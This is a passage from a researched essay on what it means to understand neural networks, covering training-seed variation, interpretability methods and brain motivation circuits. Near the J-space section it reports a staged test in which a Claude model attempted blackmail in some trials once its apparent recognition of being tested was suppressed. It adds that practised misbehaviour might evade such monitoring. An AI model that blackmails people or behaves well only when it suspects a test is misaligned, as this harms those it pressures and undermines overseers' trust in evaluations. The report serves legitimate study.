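Replying to Lillicrap and Kording in *What does it mean to understand?*, Ierusalem and Senin (2019) object that understanding a network's code is different from understanding the network. They also argue that shortness is not what makes code easy to understand, since people would still understand the code better if a model had 1,000 weights and 10,000 lines of code. A programmer who finds a mistake in code can explain what it affects, but someone who makes a mistake in a network's architecture often can't explain its effects.

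As a test, they propose that if someone claims the best possible model for a task has 100 layers, a person who understands neural networks should be able to answer that 101 layers would be better. They also reject the gas analogy, arguing that temperature and pressure account for too few of the facts about a gas to be a good example of understanding.

Nobody could pass this test in general, and it seems too strict as a definition, since it would mean that engineers understand hardly anything they build. It does show a real gap, because even people who know the full recipe find good settings largely by trial and error. But someone could pass the test and still not know what a particular network had learned, because the best design might produce several networks that score equally well and work differently.

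### One recipe, many networks

A recipe normally leaves the starting weights and the order of the training examples to chance. Both depend on random numbers that the computer generates from a number called the seed. If the recipe explains what a network learned, training again with a different seed should produce a network that has learned the same things. Adding the seed to the recipe would fix every weight, apart from small differences between computers, but the only general way to find out what that recipe produces is to run it and examine the result.

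D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on new data of the same kind as the training data. They give an example from epidemiology. If I people out of N are infected and S are still susceptible, then

dI/dt = βIS/N − I/D,

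where β is the rate at which an infected person passes on the disease and D is the average length of an infection. Early in an epidemic, S/N is close to 1, so infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D. Early data reveal this difference but not β or D separately. For instance, β = 0.3 per day with D = 10 days gives a rate of 0.2, and so does β = 0.7 with D = 2. At the epidemic's peak, about 30 per cent of the population is infected if infections last ten days, but less than 5 per cent if they last two. When D'Amour and colleagues fitted such a model by gradient descent, its forecast depended on the value of D from which they started.

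They then trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in their random seeds. Accuracy on ordinary photographs averaged 75.9 per cent, with a standard deviation of 0.11 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, it averaged 19.7 per cent, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, more than 20 times as large. The classifiers that did best on ordinary photographs did not reliably do best on the pixelated ones. Even on ordinary photographs, two classifiers typically disagreed on 16 per cent of the images.

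McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, found much larger differences on a language task. They fine-tuned the language model BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The runs began with the same pretrained weights and differed only in the starting weights of the small classifier on top and the order of the examples. The table gives the lowest and highest accuracy among the 100 networks. In the last three rows, the second sentence does not follow from the first, and guessing would score 50 per cent.

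| Test | Lowest (%) | Highest (%) |
|---|---|---|
| New examples like the training data | 83.6 | 84.8 |
| "The doctor visited the lawyer." "The lawyer visited the doctor." | 0 | 66.2 |
| "The judge behind the manager saw the doctors." "The doctors saw the manager." | 4 | 76 |
| "The senators were helped by the managers." "The senators helped the managers." | 0 | 4 |

Many of the networks seem to have learned to label a sentence as following from another if it reuses words from that sentence. This shortcut works well enough on the training data that the networks' ordinary scores were almost identical. But the recipe did determine one of the failures, since all 100 networks got nearly every passive sentence wrong.

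Some variation between seeds comes from the test rather than the networks. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing. The standard deviation of the error rate was 0.80 percentage points for the smaller model and 2.24 for the larger. Jordan estimated that an unlimited number of test questions would reduce these to 0.21 and 2.08, so most of the smaller model's variation was noise from the test. This noise can't explain McCoy and colleagues' results. If errors were independent, even a test of 100 sentences would give a standard deviation of at most 5 points, and theirs was 17 for the sentences about the doctor and the lawyer.

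These networks also differ detectably in their weights. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) cites a study by Juneja and colleagues, who grouped McCoy's 100 networks by whether low-loss paths through the space of weights connected them. The result was essentially the same two groups as sorting the networks by their use of grammar. Someone would still have to test the behaviour of at least one network to learn which group was which. After that, comparing weights could show which group another network belonged to, which accuracy on ordinary examples could not.

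### Repeating the whole of training

McCoy and colleagues suspected that the networks would have varied even more if BERT's pretraining had also started afresh each time. Van der Wal and colleagues studied pretraining itself, with ten seeds at each of five model sizes. At each size, the runs reached similar accuracy, went through similar phases of learning at about the same time, and represented grammatical information in similar ways. The only two exceptions among the 50 runs were 410-million-parameter models whose loss spiked and whose performance dropped suddenly.

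Individual answers were much less consistent. The researchers measured agreement by

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement),

which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. On two multiple-choice science tests, κ was about 0.5 between seeds at the end of training. If there are four options and models choose each equally often, chance agreement is 25 per cent, so κ = 0.5 means that two models gave the same answer to 62.5 per cent of the questions. Some of the disagreement is probably guesswork, since these were small models, and two models that guess can disagree without having learned anything different.

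Van der Wal and colleagues calculated aggregate statistics, such as the size and variance of the weights, throughout training and used them to sort each run's history into five states. This helped identify the two unusual runs, which departed from the normal sequence of states long before their test scores fell. But reliably predicting a run's final performance took at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps, so the method could diagnose an individual run but not forecast its outcome from the recipe.

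Zhao and colleagues used more seeds and found that some abilities are close to all-or-nothing. They trained transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, using 200 seeds per network size. Networks with one layer always failed the longer sums, though they were perfect at the lengths used in training. With three or more layers, some seeds succeeded and others failed, and the proportion that succeeded rose gradually with size. A researcher who trained only one network at each size could easily have concluded that the ability appeared suddenly at a particular size.

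They found a similar split in Qwen2.5-0.5B, a language model with about half a billion parameters. They randomly reset its last attention layer and its output layer 80 times, each time continuing training on news articles mixed with multiple-choice questions. When the questions made up 10 per cent of the data, one group of models scored close to zero because they could not answer in the required format, and another scored 25 per cent or more, which is at least as good as guessing. The models' loss on the training data showed no such split. The split remained when they measured the loss on the multiple-choice questions, so it was not a side effect of marking answers as simply right or wrong.

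In the experiment with questions about unicorns, each larger network was more consistent, but the larger networks differed more from one another. When 90 per cent of the sentences favoured the main-clause rule, most three-layer networks scored around 70 per cent, which suggests that they applied neither rule consistently. Most six-layer networks scored 100 per cent, but some scored zero because they had learned the word-order rule.

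### What a recipe settles

A training recipe determines a behaviour if nearly all the networks it is likely to produce share that behaviour. The architecture can guarantee this, as when it makes the network that adds modulo 23 treat x + y and y + x alike. Training data can also lead every run to the same behaviour, which is probably why all 100 BERTs failed on passive sentences.

Training runs that differ only in their random seed often reach similar losses, which *a few thoughts on hyperparams for a better learning theory* compares to the law of large numbers. Suppose there are 10,000 skills, and each run learns each one independently with a probability of one half. Most runs will learn 5,000 skills, give or take about 100, so their average scores will be almost the same. Yet two runs will match on any particular skill only half the time. Real skills are not independent, but this explains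 how a recipe can determine a network's loss while leaving much of what the network can do to chance.

The recipe is least informative where several rules fit the training data but give different outputs on other inputs, or where a network is barely large enough to learn something. In these cases it gives at most a probability for each outcome, which researchers currently have to estimate by training many networks. If 80 seeds all produce the same behaviour, we can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 4 per cent of seeds would produce a different one. With ten seeds, the limit is about 26 per cent. Training the largest models many times is too expensive, so researchers have to examine the model itself to find out which rule it learned. A behavioural test may be enough if someone thinks of the right one, as McCoy and colleagues did with the doctor and the lawyer. Evidence of differences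 nobody has thought to test would have to come from inside the network.

McCoy and colleagues point out that children hear very different sentences yet develop similar grammars, which suggests that the human training recipe determines more about language than BERT's does. If so, Lillicrap and Kording's advice may work better for brains than for the networks that inspired it, at least for abilities and drives that nearly everyone shares. It would be much less useful for explaining what one person remembers or believes.

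## Describing a trained network by features, circuits and algorithms

Anyone who examines the inside of a trained network to find out which rule it learned must first decide what to count as a part. Neurons are the obvious choice because the architecture already separates them. This works in the network that adds modulo 23, where each neuron carries a single cosine wave, but in larger networks a neuron often has no single function.

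### Why single neurons are often poor units

A neuron is polysemantic if it responds to several features, often unrelated ones. According to *Unboxing the Black Box*, this happens because a network may have to represent more features than it has neurons.

Suppose two neurons, which pass their incoming sums through unchanged, have to represent three features. The network can give each feature its own direction in the plane of the two activations, 120 degrees apart:

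d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−½, √3/2), d₃ = (−½, −√3/2).

If only feature 1 is present, the activations are (1, 0). A later layer can detect each feature by multiplying the activations by that feature's direction, adding the two products and replacing negative totals with zero. The result is 1 for feature 1 and 0 for the other two, whose totals are both −½. Two neurons can therefore represent three features without error, as long as only one is present at a time. If features 1 and 2 occur together, the activations are (½, √3/2), and the result for each of them is ½ instead of 1.

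Researchers call this arrangement superposition. It works best when features occur rarely, because two features then occur together even more rarely. An observer who recorded only the first neuron would see it react to all three features but could not tell features 2 and 3 apart.

In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) collect evidence from brains and artificial networks that studying single neurons can mislead researchers. In the prefrontal cortex, researchers could still read task variables from a population's activity after leaving out the neurons that were individually selective for them. In artificial networks, a neuron's selectivity is sometimes a poor guide to how much the network's performance depends on that neuron. But other researchers have found single neurons with a recognisable meaning, and manipulating them changed behaviour.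 Hu and colleagues conclude that the choice of unit is a hypothesis, which researchers should test against larger and smaller units.

### Extracting features with sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that researchers train to rewrite activations as a short list of features. For a list of activations h, it computes

f = max(0, W_e·h + b) and ĥ = W_d·f + c,

usually with many more entries in f than in h. Training minimises

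|h − ĥ|² + λ·(f₁ + f₂ + …).

The first term penalises errors in the reconstruction ĥ, and the second, weighted by λ, penalises using many features at once. Each column of W_d is a candidate feature direction. For the two neurons above, an autoencoder with three entries in f could recover the three directions almost exactly. In a language model, researchers label a feature based on the texts that activate it strongly, then check the label by strengthening or deleting the feature and observing how the output changes.

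To find out how much behaviour the features recover, researchers can put ĥ in place of h and let the network finish its calculation. Let L be the normal loss, L₀ the loss after deleting the activations altogether, and L_S the loss with the reconstruction. The share of the loss recovered is

(L₀ − L_S)/(L₀ − L).

If L = 2.0, L₀ = 10 and L_S = 2.4, the share is 95 per cent. This is less impressive than it looks, because a network missing a whole layer's activations is a very low baseline. Under a scaling law with an exponent of 0.05, a model with a loss of 2.4 would have used about 1/38 as much training computation as one with a loss of 2.0. The missing 5 per cent could therefore include much of the difference between a strong model and a far weaker one.

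Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, cite evidence that reconstruction errors are significant in practice. They also doubt that sparsity is the right thing to optimise. For example, suppose "red" and "square" are directions of length 1 at right angles. For an activation containing both, the sparsity penalty is 2λ with separate features but only about 1.4λ with a single "red square" feature. If red squares are common enough, the autoencoder can reduce its penalty by using a feature for the combination, even if the network handles colour and shape separately.

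The features found also depend on the experimenter's settings. Williams and colleagues describe feature splitting, in which the same network yields either a few coarse features or many fine ones, and researchers have no principled basis for preferring one set. Separately trained autoencoders can also find different individual features. Hu and colleagues report that the subspaces, or sets of directions, spanned by groups of features are more consistent across such autoencoders. This suggests that the groups reflect the network, while the finer divisions partly reflect the autoencoder.

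### Linking features into circuits

An attribution graph shows how features combined to produce one particular output. To build one, researchers first train a sparse stand-in for each layer's nonlinear calculation, which uses features to predict the layer's output from its input. They then run the model on a prompt and hold its attention pattern fixed. (Attention moves information between words in a transformer, and the pattern sets how much each word draws on earlier ones.) The input to each feature is then approximately a sum of the earlier features' activations, each multiplied by a constant connection strength.

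The graph has a node for every active feature, an arrow for every sizeable contribution, and error nodes for whatever the stand-ins fail to reproduce. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a path might run from "spins" and "webs" through a spider feature to the answer 8. Researchers would test that path by suppressing the spider feature in the original model. Even if the test succeeded, the graph would cover only this prompt. It also would not explain why the model drew on the word "webs", because researchers hold the attention pattern fixed when they build the graph.

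In *Understanding Large Language Models*, Keller and Eisenmann (2026) review evidence that language models contain circuits for multi-step reasoning, but they judge that current methods are far from explaining all of a model's behaviours and capabilities.

One of the most studied circuits completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to" with "Mary". *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) reports that other researchers found the same circuit in two sizes of the model GPT-2, and a different one in the Pythia family. The Pythia circuit worked the same way at every size, although larger models used more components. Hu and colleagues see a general pattern here, in which an algorithm often stays the same when the components that carry it out change. A model's predictions on ordinary text are much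 harder to explain than its predictions on one kind of sentence. A search for the circuit that predicts the next word may identify the entire model as important, without narrowing down what the researcher has to explain.

Deleting or silencing a component can also give a false impression of what it does. Hu and colleagues point out that when researchers delete attention heads (the separate units within an attention layer), later parts of the network partly compensate, to a degree that varies with the input. In zebra finches, suddenly silencing one song region disrupts singing at once, whereas permanently destroying it causes only a temporary deficit. Sudden silencing also disturbs downstream circuits, so its effect overstates how much singing depends on that region.

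Deleting one component therefore rarely identifies its role, but combining deletions may. Hu and colleagues cite an experiment on mice preparing a movement. When researchers briefly silenced a planning area in one hemisphere, its activity soon returned to the planned pattern. When they silenced the area in both hemispheres, the activity did not recover before the end of the delay preceding the movement. Together, the results showed that either hemisphere could maintain the plan and restore it in the other.

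### Splitting the weights into components

Braun and colleagues start from the weights, since training stores a network's mechanisms there. Their method, attribution-based parameter decomposition, splits the full list of weights θ into components of the same length:

θ = P₁ + P₂ + … + P_C.

The components should add up to the original weights. For any input, as few of them as possible should be needed to reproduce the network's output. Each one should also be simple, meaning that its matrices should have low rank and so act on few independent directions.

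A layer with four weights shows how this differs from sorting weights or neurons into groups. Write the layer as W = [3 1; 1 3], with the semicolon separating the rows, and split it into

A = [2 2; 2 2] and B = [1 −1; −1 1].

Suppose the weight matrix W = [3 1; 1 3] is the sum of two rank-1 components, A = [2 2; 2 2] and B = [1 −1; −1 1], and every input is a multiple of (1, 1) or (1, −1). W maps (1, 1) to (4, 4). A alone gives the same output, and B gives (0, 0). W maps (1, −1) to (2, −2). B alone gives that output, and A gives (0, 0). Each input therefore needs only one component. W can also be split by neuron, into [3 1; 0 0] and [0 0; 1 3], but then every input needs both parts. Each of the four weights in W is the sum of a nonzero entry from A and a nonzero entry from B, so an observer could not isolate either component by choosing which weights to read.

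The best way to split W depends on the inputs as well as the weights. If every input were a multiple of (1, 0) or of (0, 1), each input would need both A and B, and splitting W by columns would be better. The right components of a network depend on the range of cases under study, as does the right amount of detail in explaining why Sophie pecked.

Braun and colleagues find the components by training. For each input, they use gradients to estimate how strongly each component affects the output. They keep the most influential ones, run the network using only their sum, and adjust the components to bring the output closer to the original. They estimate the effects because measuring them exactly would take a separate run for every combination of deleted components, which is more than 10^30 runs for 100 components.

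They tested the method on three toy networks whose mechanisms they knew. One stored more features than it had neurons, another computed more nonlinear functions than it had neurons, and the third spread such functions over several layers. The method recovered the mechanisms in all three with small errors. The third result is the most distinctive, because autoencoders trained on one layer's activations at a time have no direct way to find a mechanism that spans layers.

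The toy networks are much simpler than a language model, however. Braun and colleagues list the amount of computation required and sensitivity to training settings as unsolved problems. Each component starts with as many numbers as the network has weights, so a thousand components for a model with a billion parameters would involve a trillion numbers. The method also separates two mechanisms only if some inputs use one without the other. In the 23-number network, every sum uses all 11 frequencies, so this criterion would give no reason to separate the 11 groups of neurons.

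Where parameter decomposition works, it gives a small description of what the network does on each input. The method uses every weight to produce that description, so its success is not evidence that a sample of the weights would be enough.

### Testing an algorithm with causal abstraction

Features, circuits and weight components are parts of a network, while an algorithm is a claim about what those parts do together. Causal abstraction is a way to test such a claim.

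Suppose a network adds three numbers, a, b and c. A researcher suspects that it first computes S = a + b and then adds c, and has found a part of the network that seems to hold S. The researcher runs the network on 4, 5 and 6 and records that part's activations, then runs it on 1, 2 and 3 but replaces the part's activations with the recorded ones. If the researcher is right, this changes S from 3 to 9, so the network should output 9 + 3 = 12 instead of 6.

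In general, the researcher needs a mapping that translates the network's activations into values of the simple model's variables. The simple model is a causal abstraction of the network if changing the network and then translating the result always gives the same values as translating first and then making the corresponding change in the simple model.

A single correct swap proves little, and this one can't show which sum the part holds. The output would also be 12 if the part held a + c (10 + 2) or b + c (11 + 1). If the replacement came from 4, 6 and 9 instead, a + b would give 13, a + c would give 15 and b + c would give 16. Researchers therefore try many swaps and report how often the output matches the prediction.

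### When several descriptions fit

An explanation that passes these tests may not be the only one that does. Sun and Toneva cite a 2025 result by Méloux and colleagues, who found that one circuit can fit several algorithms and one algorithm can fit several circuits in the same network. This can happen when a network duplicates a calculation. If two groups of neurons each compute the correct answer and the network outputs the larger of the two results, deleting just one of them doesn't change the output. A search for the smallest circuit that reproduces the behaviour could return either group. Either is enough to predict the output, but predicting what happens when one group fails requires knowing about both.

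Another weakness of causal abstraction is that its definition does not require the mapping between network and algorithm to be simple. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under assumptions they consider reasonable, an arbitrarily powerful mapping can match any neural network to any algorithm.

The three-number adder shows how this can happen. Suppose some layer's activations differ for every possible input and the network always adds correctly. A sufficiently complicated mapping can recover a, b and c from the activations and calculate a + b itself. The researcher can then change S from 3 to 9, while keeping c = 3, by replacing the activations with those for the input 4, 5, 3. The network outputs 12, as predicted, even if it actually adds b and c first, so the researcher credits the network with a sum that the mapping calculated.

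Most researchers avoid this by allowing only linear mappings, on the hypothesis that networks encode features as directions. The restriction is justified only as far as that hypothesis holds, and it does not settle every case. If a layer holds a, b and c in three separate neurons, researchers can still use a linear mapping to read off a + b and change it. The swap would succeed even if the next layer added all three numbers at once. Sutter and colleagues conclude that causal abstraction is informative only when combined with an assumption about how networks encode information. They see no principled way to trade off a mapping's complexity against its accuracy without such an assumption.

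Sun and Toneva respond to non-uniqueness by asking a smaller question, whether two networks use the same algorithm, whatever that algorithm may be. They make variants of each network by altering components outside its circuit, which should leave the algorithm unchanged. They then compare activations. If two networks share an algorithm, each should resemble the other about as often as it resembles its own variant. Every round includes one comparison from each side, and the score is

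1 − |w − 1|,

where w is the average number of times per round that a network is closer to its own variant. If the networks are indistinguishable, w is about 1 and so is the score. If each is always closer to its own variant, w is 2 and the score is 0.

They calibrated the score on 600 small transformers that decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each of 1 to 10 exactly once. The networks followed six known procedures, four based on sorting the list and two on counting. Pairs of networks that followed the same procedure scored high. Scores averaged 0.43 among the sorting procedures and 0.01 between sorting and counting. On the sentences about John and Mary, scores averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two model families and 0.13 between them, although two pairs from different families scored higher for reasons that are still unclear.

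If a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters uses the same algorithm as one with 160 million, researchers can interpret the small one and apply the result to the large one. The method lets them identify the algorithm only once, but they still have to find the circuits, because they need to know which components lie outside a circuit before they can make the variants.

### When the search takes too long

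Finding a circuit may be impractical even when everyone agrees on what would count as one. The evidence that the search is hard comes from proofs, because a large number of candidates doesn't by itself make a problem hard. A layer of 512 neurons has 2^512, or about 10^154, subsets, which is too many to check. But a route planner can find the shortest route between two cities without trying every one.

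Adolfi and van Rooij (2023), in *Resource demands of an implementationist approach to cognition*, proved that understanding circuits would remain computationally hard even without many of the practical obstacles, and even if an approximate answer were enough. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, examined many versions of the search for circuits in artificial networks and found many of them intractable.

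"Intractable" here means that no method is likely to solve every instance of the problem in a reasonable time as networks grow. Some networks can still be solved, as researchers showed by reverse-engineering the modular adders, and training may tend to produce easier ones. But without reason to believe that a particular network is easy, researchers have to rely on shortcuts, which can return a circuit that is larger than necessary or incomplete. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) pursues automated searches whose results come with provable guarantees, which would at least let researchers know what they had found.

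These proofs bear on how much must be observed because they apply to networks that researchers can see completely. If neuroscientists could record every neuron and synapse in a brain, they would face the same kind of search.

### How much to aim for

Because of these obstacles, researchers disagree about how ambitious to be. The most ambitious aim is full reverse engineering, which Braun and colleagues describe as mapping a network's parameters to algorithms that people can understand. The argument for it is that only a complete account would include mechanisms nobody thought to look for. The arguments against it are that no one has produced such an account of a large model, and that the results on uniqueness suggest there may be no single account.

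Williams and colleagues think that different purposes may call for different ways of dividing a network, and they would judge each division by how well it supports prediction, intervention and causal understanding. Feature splitting is less worrying by this standard. But if two descriptions predict different results for the same intervention, at least one is wrong whatever the purpose.

A top-down approach starts from a high-level representation or behaviour and looks for lower-level parts only when the question requires them. In 2025, Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott criticised mechanistic interpretability as reductionist. Williams and colleagues reply that mechanisms exist at many levels, as they do in biology, where an organ's mechanism is as real as a cell's. Their reply is a good defence of the word "mechanistic", but it doesn't settle whether researchers should study small parts or large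 ones.

In *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry*, Holtzman and Tan (2025) defend studying language models through prompts, which doesn't require looking inside the network. They compare the models to an intelligent alien species. People could learn things by playing card games with the aliens that would be hard to learn by dissecting them. Carefully varied prompts have revealed abilities that nobody predicted, such as solving more maths problems after an instruction to think step by step. They have also exposed odd limits. For example, one model could decode a simple cipher but had trouble encoding a message in it. Holtzman and Tan argue that interpretability has so far largely confirmed hypotheses that people already held, and they cite several studies that found sparse autoencoders unreliable.

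They see prompting as a complement to internal methods. This seems right, because prompting is quick and works on the largest models but has the usual limits of behavioural tests.

### A test of a coarser level

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) tried a description much coarser than a circuit. They work at the AI company Anthropic and studied its Claude models, mainly Sonnet 4.5. They started from global workspace theory, in which most of the brain's processing happens in separate specialised systems, while a small amount of information becomes available to many of them at once. They asked whether a few representations play a similar role in a language model, and took no position on whether models have experiences.

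A transformer keeps a vector of activations for each word or piece of a word in its input, and every layer adds to that vector. For each layer ℓ, the team calculated how a small change in the vector h_ℓ would change the final vector h_final at the same position and at later ones. They averaged the results over a thousand prompts:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final/∂h_ℓ.

Multiplying an activation vector by J_ℓ, and then by the table that the model uses to choose its output, gives a score for every entry in the vocabulary. High scores identify words that the activations tend to make the model produce, now or later. Averaging J_ℓ over many prompts removes effects peculiar to any one of them. This procedure, the Jacobian lens, gives each vocabulary entry its own direction in the activations. In the middle layers, about 25 of these directions are typically active at once, and together they account for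 less than 10 per cent of the variation in activations. The team uses the name J-space for the part of the activations that a few such directions can describe.

For the prompt about the animal that spins webs, the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word was in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the spider direction with the ant direction, the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 two-step questions like this one, such swaps produced the predicted answer 70 per cent of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54 per cent in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

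The lens picks out directions by their effect on the model's output, so they would be expected to affect its answers. To test whether other directions could have the same effect, the team built a representation of each concept without the lens and split it into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. They then swapped each part separately. In one task, the model had to think of an item, such as a sport, and name it. A swap succeeded if the new item was among the model's five most likely answers. On two-step questions, the answer expected from the swap had to be the model's most likely answer.

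| What the team swapped | Naming an item (% successful) | Two-step questions (% successful) |
|---|---|---|
| Lens directions | 88 | 60 |
| Part of the concept inside the J-space | 59 | 61 |
| Remainder | 5 | 28 |
| Remainder, with the J-space held fixed | 0 | 6 |

On the two-step questions, the part of the representation inside the J-space typically accounted for only 10 to 15 per cent of the variance. As with super weights, a component's size was a poor indicator of its importance.

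Other tasks bypassed the J-space. The team gave the model passages in Spanish and replaced the Spanish direction with the French one. When asked which language the passage was in, the model answered French. When asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. "Spanish" appeared in the lens about equally often in all these tasks, so its appearance there did not show that the model was using it. Hu and colleagues likewise warn that a system can contain information without using it.

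The team also deleted the ten strongest lens directions at each position. The heaviest version of this deletion reduced accuracy on two-step questions almost to zero but barely affected multiple-choice tests and judgements of whether a text was positive or negative. Performance on translation, summarising and writing sonnets fell well below that of an intact Haiku 4.5. Accuracy on school maths problems fell much less when the model wrote out its working, presumably because the written text then contained the intermediate results.

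A few dozen directions thus explain a good deal about one class of behaviour but very little about another. Even for the first class the explanation is incomplete, since 30 per cent or more of the two-step swaps failed. In a test that used one swap for several questions, such as a country's capital, language and continent, only 76 of 192 attempts succeeded at normal strength. The swaps worked well for countries and badly for small numbers. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or the lens may have the wrong directions for them. The lens also covers only concepts that correspond to a single vocabulary entry, and it finds almost nothing readable in the first third of the layers. That may be a property of the model or a limitation of the method.

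Outside checks are at an early stage. Hugging Face's blog post *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model, which supports the method but not the particular results for Claude. Anthropic also invited comments from Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the workspace theory of the brain. They explain in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026) that Anthropic's team was still revising its report during their exchanges, partly in response to their questions.

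The description is small, but finding it required more than partial observation of the network. Calculating J_ℓ requires tracing the effects of each activation through all the later layers, and checking that the rest of a representation matters little requires access to the rest. Once the lens has been calculated, using it requires only the activations at the layer of interest.

Whether that reading would be enough to monitor a model depends on which behaviours pass through the J-space. In a staged scenario that gave Sonnet 4.5 an opportunity for blackmail, the lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional". The model attempted blackmail in none of 180 trials, but in 13 of 180 after the team deleted the directions for such words. Its apparent recognition of the test had therefore been one cause of its good behaviour. But Gurnee and colleagues caution that sufficiently practised misbehaviour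 might bypass the J-space, as the fluent Spanish did.

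## Whether motivation can be understood from a small part of the brain

Gurnee and colleagues found that a few dozen directions in a language model's activations influenced many of its answers, but they needed the whole network to find them. Motivation in animals might be easier to study, because its sources may lie in a small region that neuroscientists can identify by anatomy before they know how it works. This depends on what "motivation" means, since people use the word for at least four different things.

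### Four meanings of motivation

An innate drive is a built-in tendency to find certain things good or bad, such as finding food good when the body is short of energy. A reward signal is brain activity at a particular moment that makes an animal more or less likely to repeat what it just did. Learned value is how good or bad experience has made a thing, place or plan seem. The animal's present state, such as hunger or thirst, explains why a mouse that ran towards food in the morning ignores the same food after a meal.

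All four have counterparts in reinforcement learning, where training makes rewarded actions more likely.

| Meaning | Example in a mouse | Counterpart in machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| Innate drive | Food is good when energy is low | The reward function, a rule for computing reward |
| Reward signal | Activity triggered by a mouthful of food | The number that the rule returns at one step |
| Learned value | The corner where food usually appears has become attractive | An estimate of future reward, stored in trained parameters |
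| Present state | The mouse has not eaten since yesterday | A variable that the reward function takes as an input |

### Where gradient descent fits

Gradient descent is missing from the table because it corresponds to the brain's learning rule, which is a different thing from motivation. Suppose a rat sees a metal lever just before something happens to it. Let V be the learned value of the lever and r the reward that follows. A simple learning rule is

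V ← V + α(r − V),

where α sets the speed of learning. This is one step of gradient descent on the loss ½(r − V)². With α = ½ and a reward of 1 each time, V rises from 0 to 0.5, 0.75 and then 0.875. If the outcome is unpleasant, so that r = −1, the same rule takes V to −0.875 after three trials. The rule determines how the rat's values change, while the rat's drives and present state determine r.

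Nobody knows whether the brain uses gradient descent, but some of its activity resembles what this rule would produce. In an essay for the magazine Asterisk, Marblestone notes that the responses of certain dopamine neurons largely match the term r − V, the reward received minus the reward expected.

The fact that gradient descent can be followed by tracking a few quantities is not evidence that motivation can be understood from a small part of the brain, because how a system learns is a separate question from what it learns to pursue. The equations for u and q in the one-input linear network hold for any target s but do not determine what s is. Similarly, a neuroscientist could work out exactly how the cortex learns and still not know what it learns to pursue.

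Motivation may in one respect be easier to find in a brain than in an artificial network. An animal's reward function has to be somewhere in its body and keeps operating throughout its life, whereas a trained network does not usually contain the code that computed its loss.

### Byrnes's two subsystems

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, has proposed which part of the brain to study to understand motivation. In *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 3. Two subsystems*, which he revised in January 2026, he divides the brain into parts that learn from scratch and parts that don't.

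More than 90 per cent of the human brain's volume belongs to what he calls the learning subsystem, which includes the cortex, hippocampus, amygdala, cerebellum and most of the basal ganglia. Its adjustable parameters start out random, so its outputs are useless at first and gradually become useful with experience. The rest of the brain, less than 10 per cent, is the steering subsystem, which consists mainly of the hypothalamus and brainstem. The hypothalamus takes up about 4 cubic centimetres, or 0.3 per cent of an adult's brain.

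Byrnes compares the steering subsystem to business logic in programming, meaning code for specific practical requirements, such as which forms to attach to a Californian tax return. When an animal is undernourished, its steering subsystem makes it feel hungry, starts rewarding the cortex for getting food, reduces fertility and growth, and dulls pain. These rules, which the genome specifies, explain why a squirrel learns to bury nuts and a person learns to seek status, even though their learning algorithms are broadly similar.

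The steering subsystem also needs its own senses. A mouse runs away when a dark shape expands overhead, because the shape is often a bird of prey. The genome could not build this reaction by connecting the visual cortex to a circuit for running away, because the cortex learns from scratch and the genome cannot specify which of its neurons, if any, will come to represent expanding dark shapes. Byrnes thinks this is why mammals have a second visual system, the superior colliculus in the brainstem, with innate detectors for such things.

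This leaves a problem, because people care about things that no innate detector could recognise, such as debts, exam grades and the opinion of a colleague. Byrnes's solution is a set of learned predictors, which he calls Thought Assessors. Marblestone explained them to Patel using a spider:

1. Something small and dark skitters towards a person. Innate circuits detect it, and the person flinches.
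2. A group of neurons in the learning subsystem, perhaps in the amygdala, learns to predict flinches from whatever else was active in the brain just beforehand. If the person recognised a spider, the neurons that represent spiders are among the useful inputs.
3. Later, someone says, "There's a spider on your back." The words activate the same spider neurons, and so the predictor, although there is nothing to see.
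4. The steering subsystem receives the prediction and can react much as it would to a real spider.

The steering subsystem receives only a predictor's signal that a flinch is coming, and never acquires the concept of a spider. According to Marblestone's essay, there may be hundreds or thousands of such predictors, for reactions such as goosebumps, crying and fleeing. One estimates how rewarding a thought is overall.

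Byrnes concludes that a map of connections in the cortex would mostly measure learned parameters and give only indirect information about the learning rule, but a map of the hypothalamus and brainstem would help show how the brain computes rewards, because he expects to find hundreds of specialised circuits there. He thinks researchers would still have to interpret that second map and run further experiments, partly because a wiring diagram omits many of the chemical signals these regions use.

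If he is right, observing only part of the brain could explain much about motivation. Marblestone told Patel that he was not sure anyone needed to map every neuron in a human brain. He would like maps of a whole mouse brain, a human steering subsystem, and the brains of several mammals with different social instincts. The resulting description might also be fairly short. Byrnes guesses, with low confidence, that a reasonably complete account of the human hypothalamus, written as informal computer code, would run to a few thousand lines.

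### Where the brain keeps its cell types

If evolution built many separate rules into the steering subsystem, that region might need many specialised cell types. In *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*, a review that had not passed peer review when it was posted in February 2026, Chen and Macosko (2026) argue that it has them. They draw on recent atlases of the mouse brain that sort cells by which genes are active in them.

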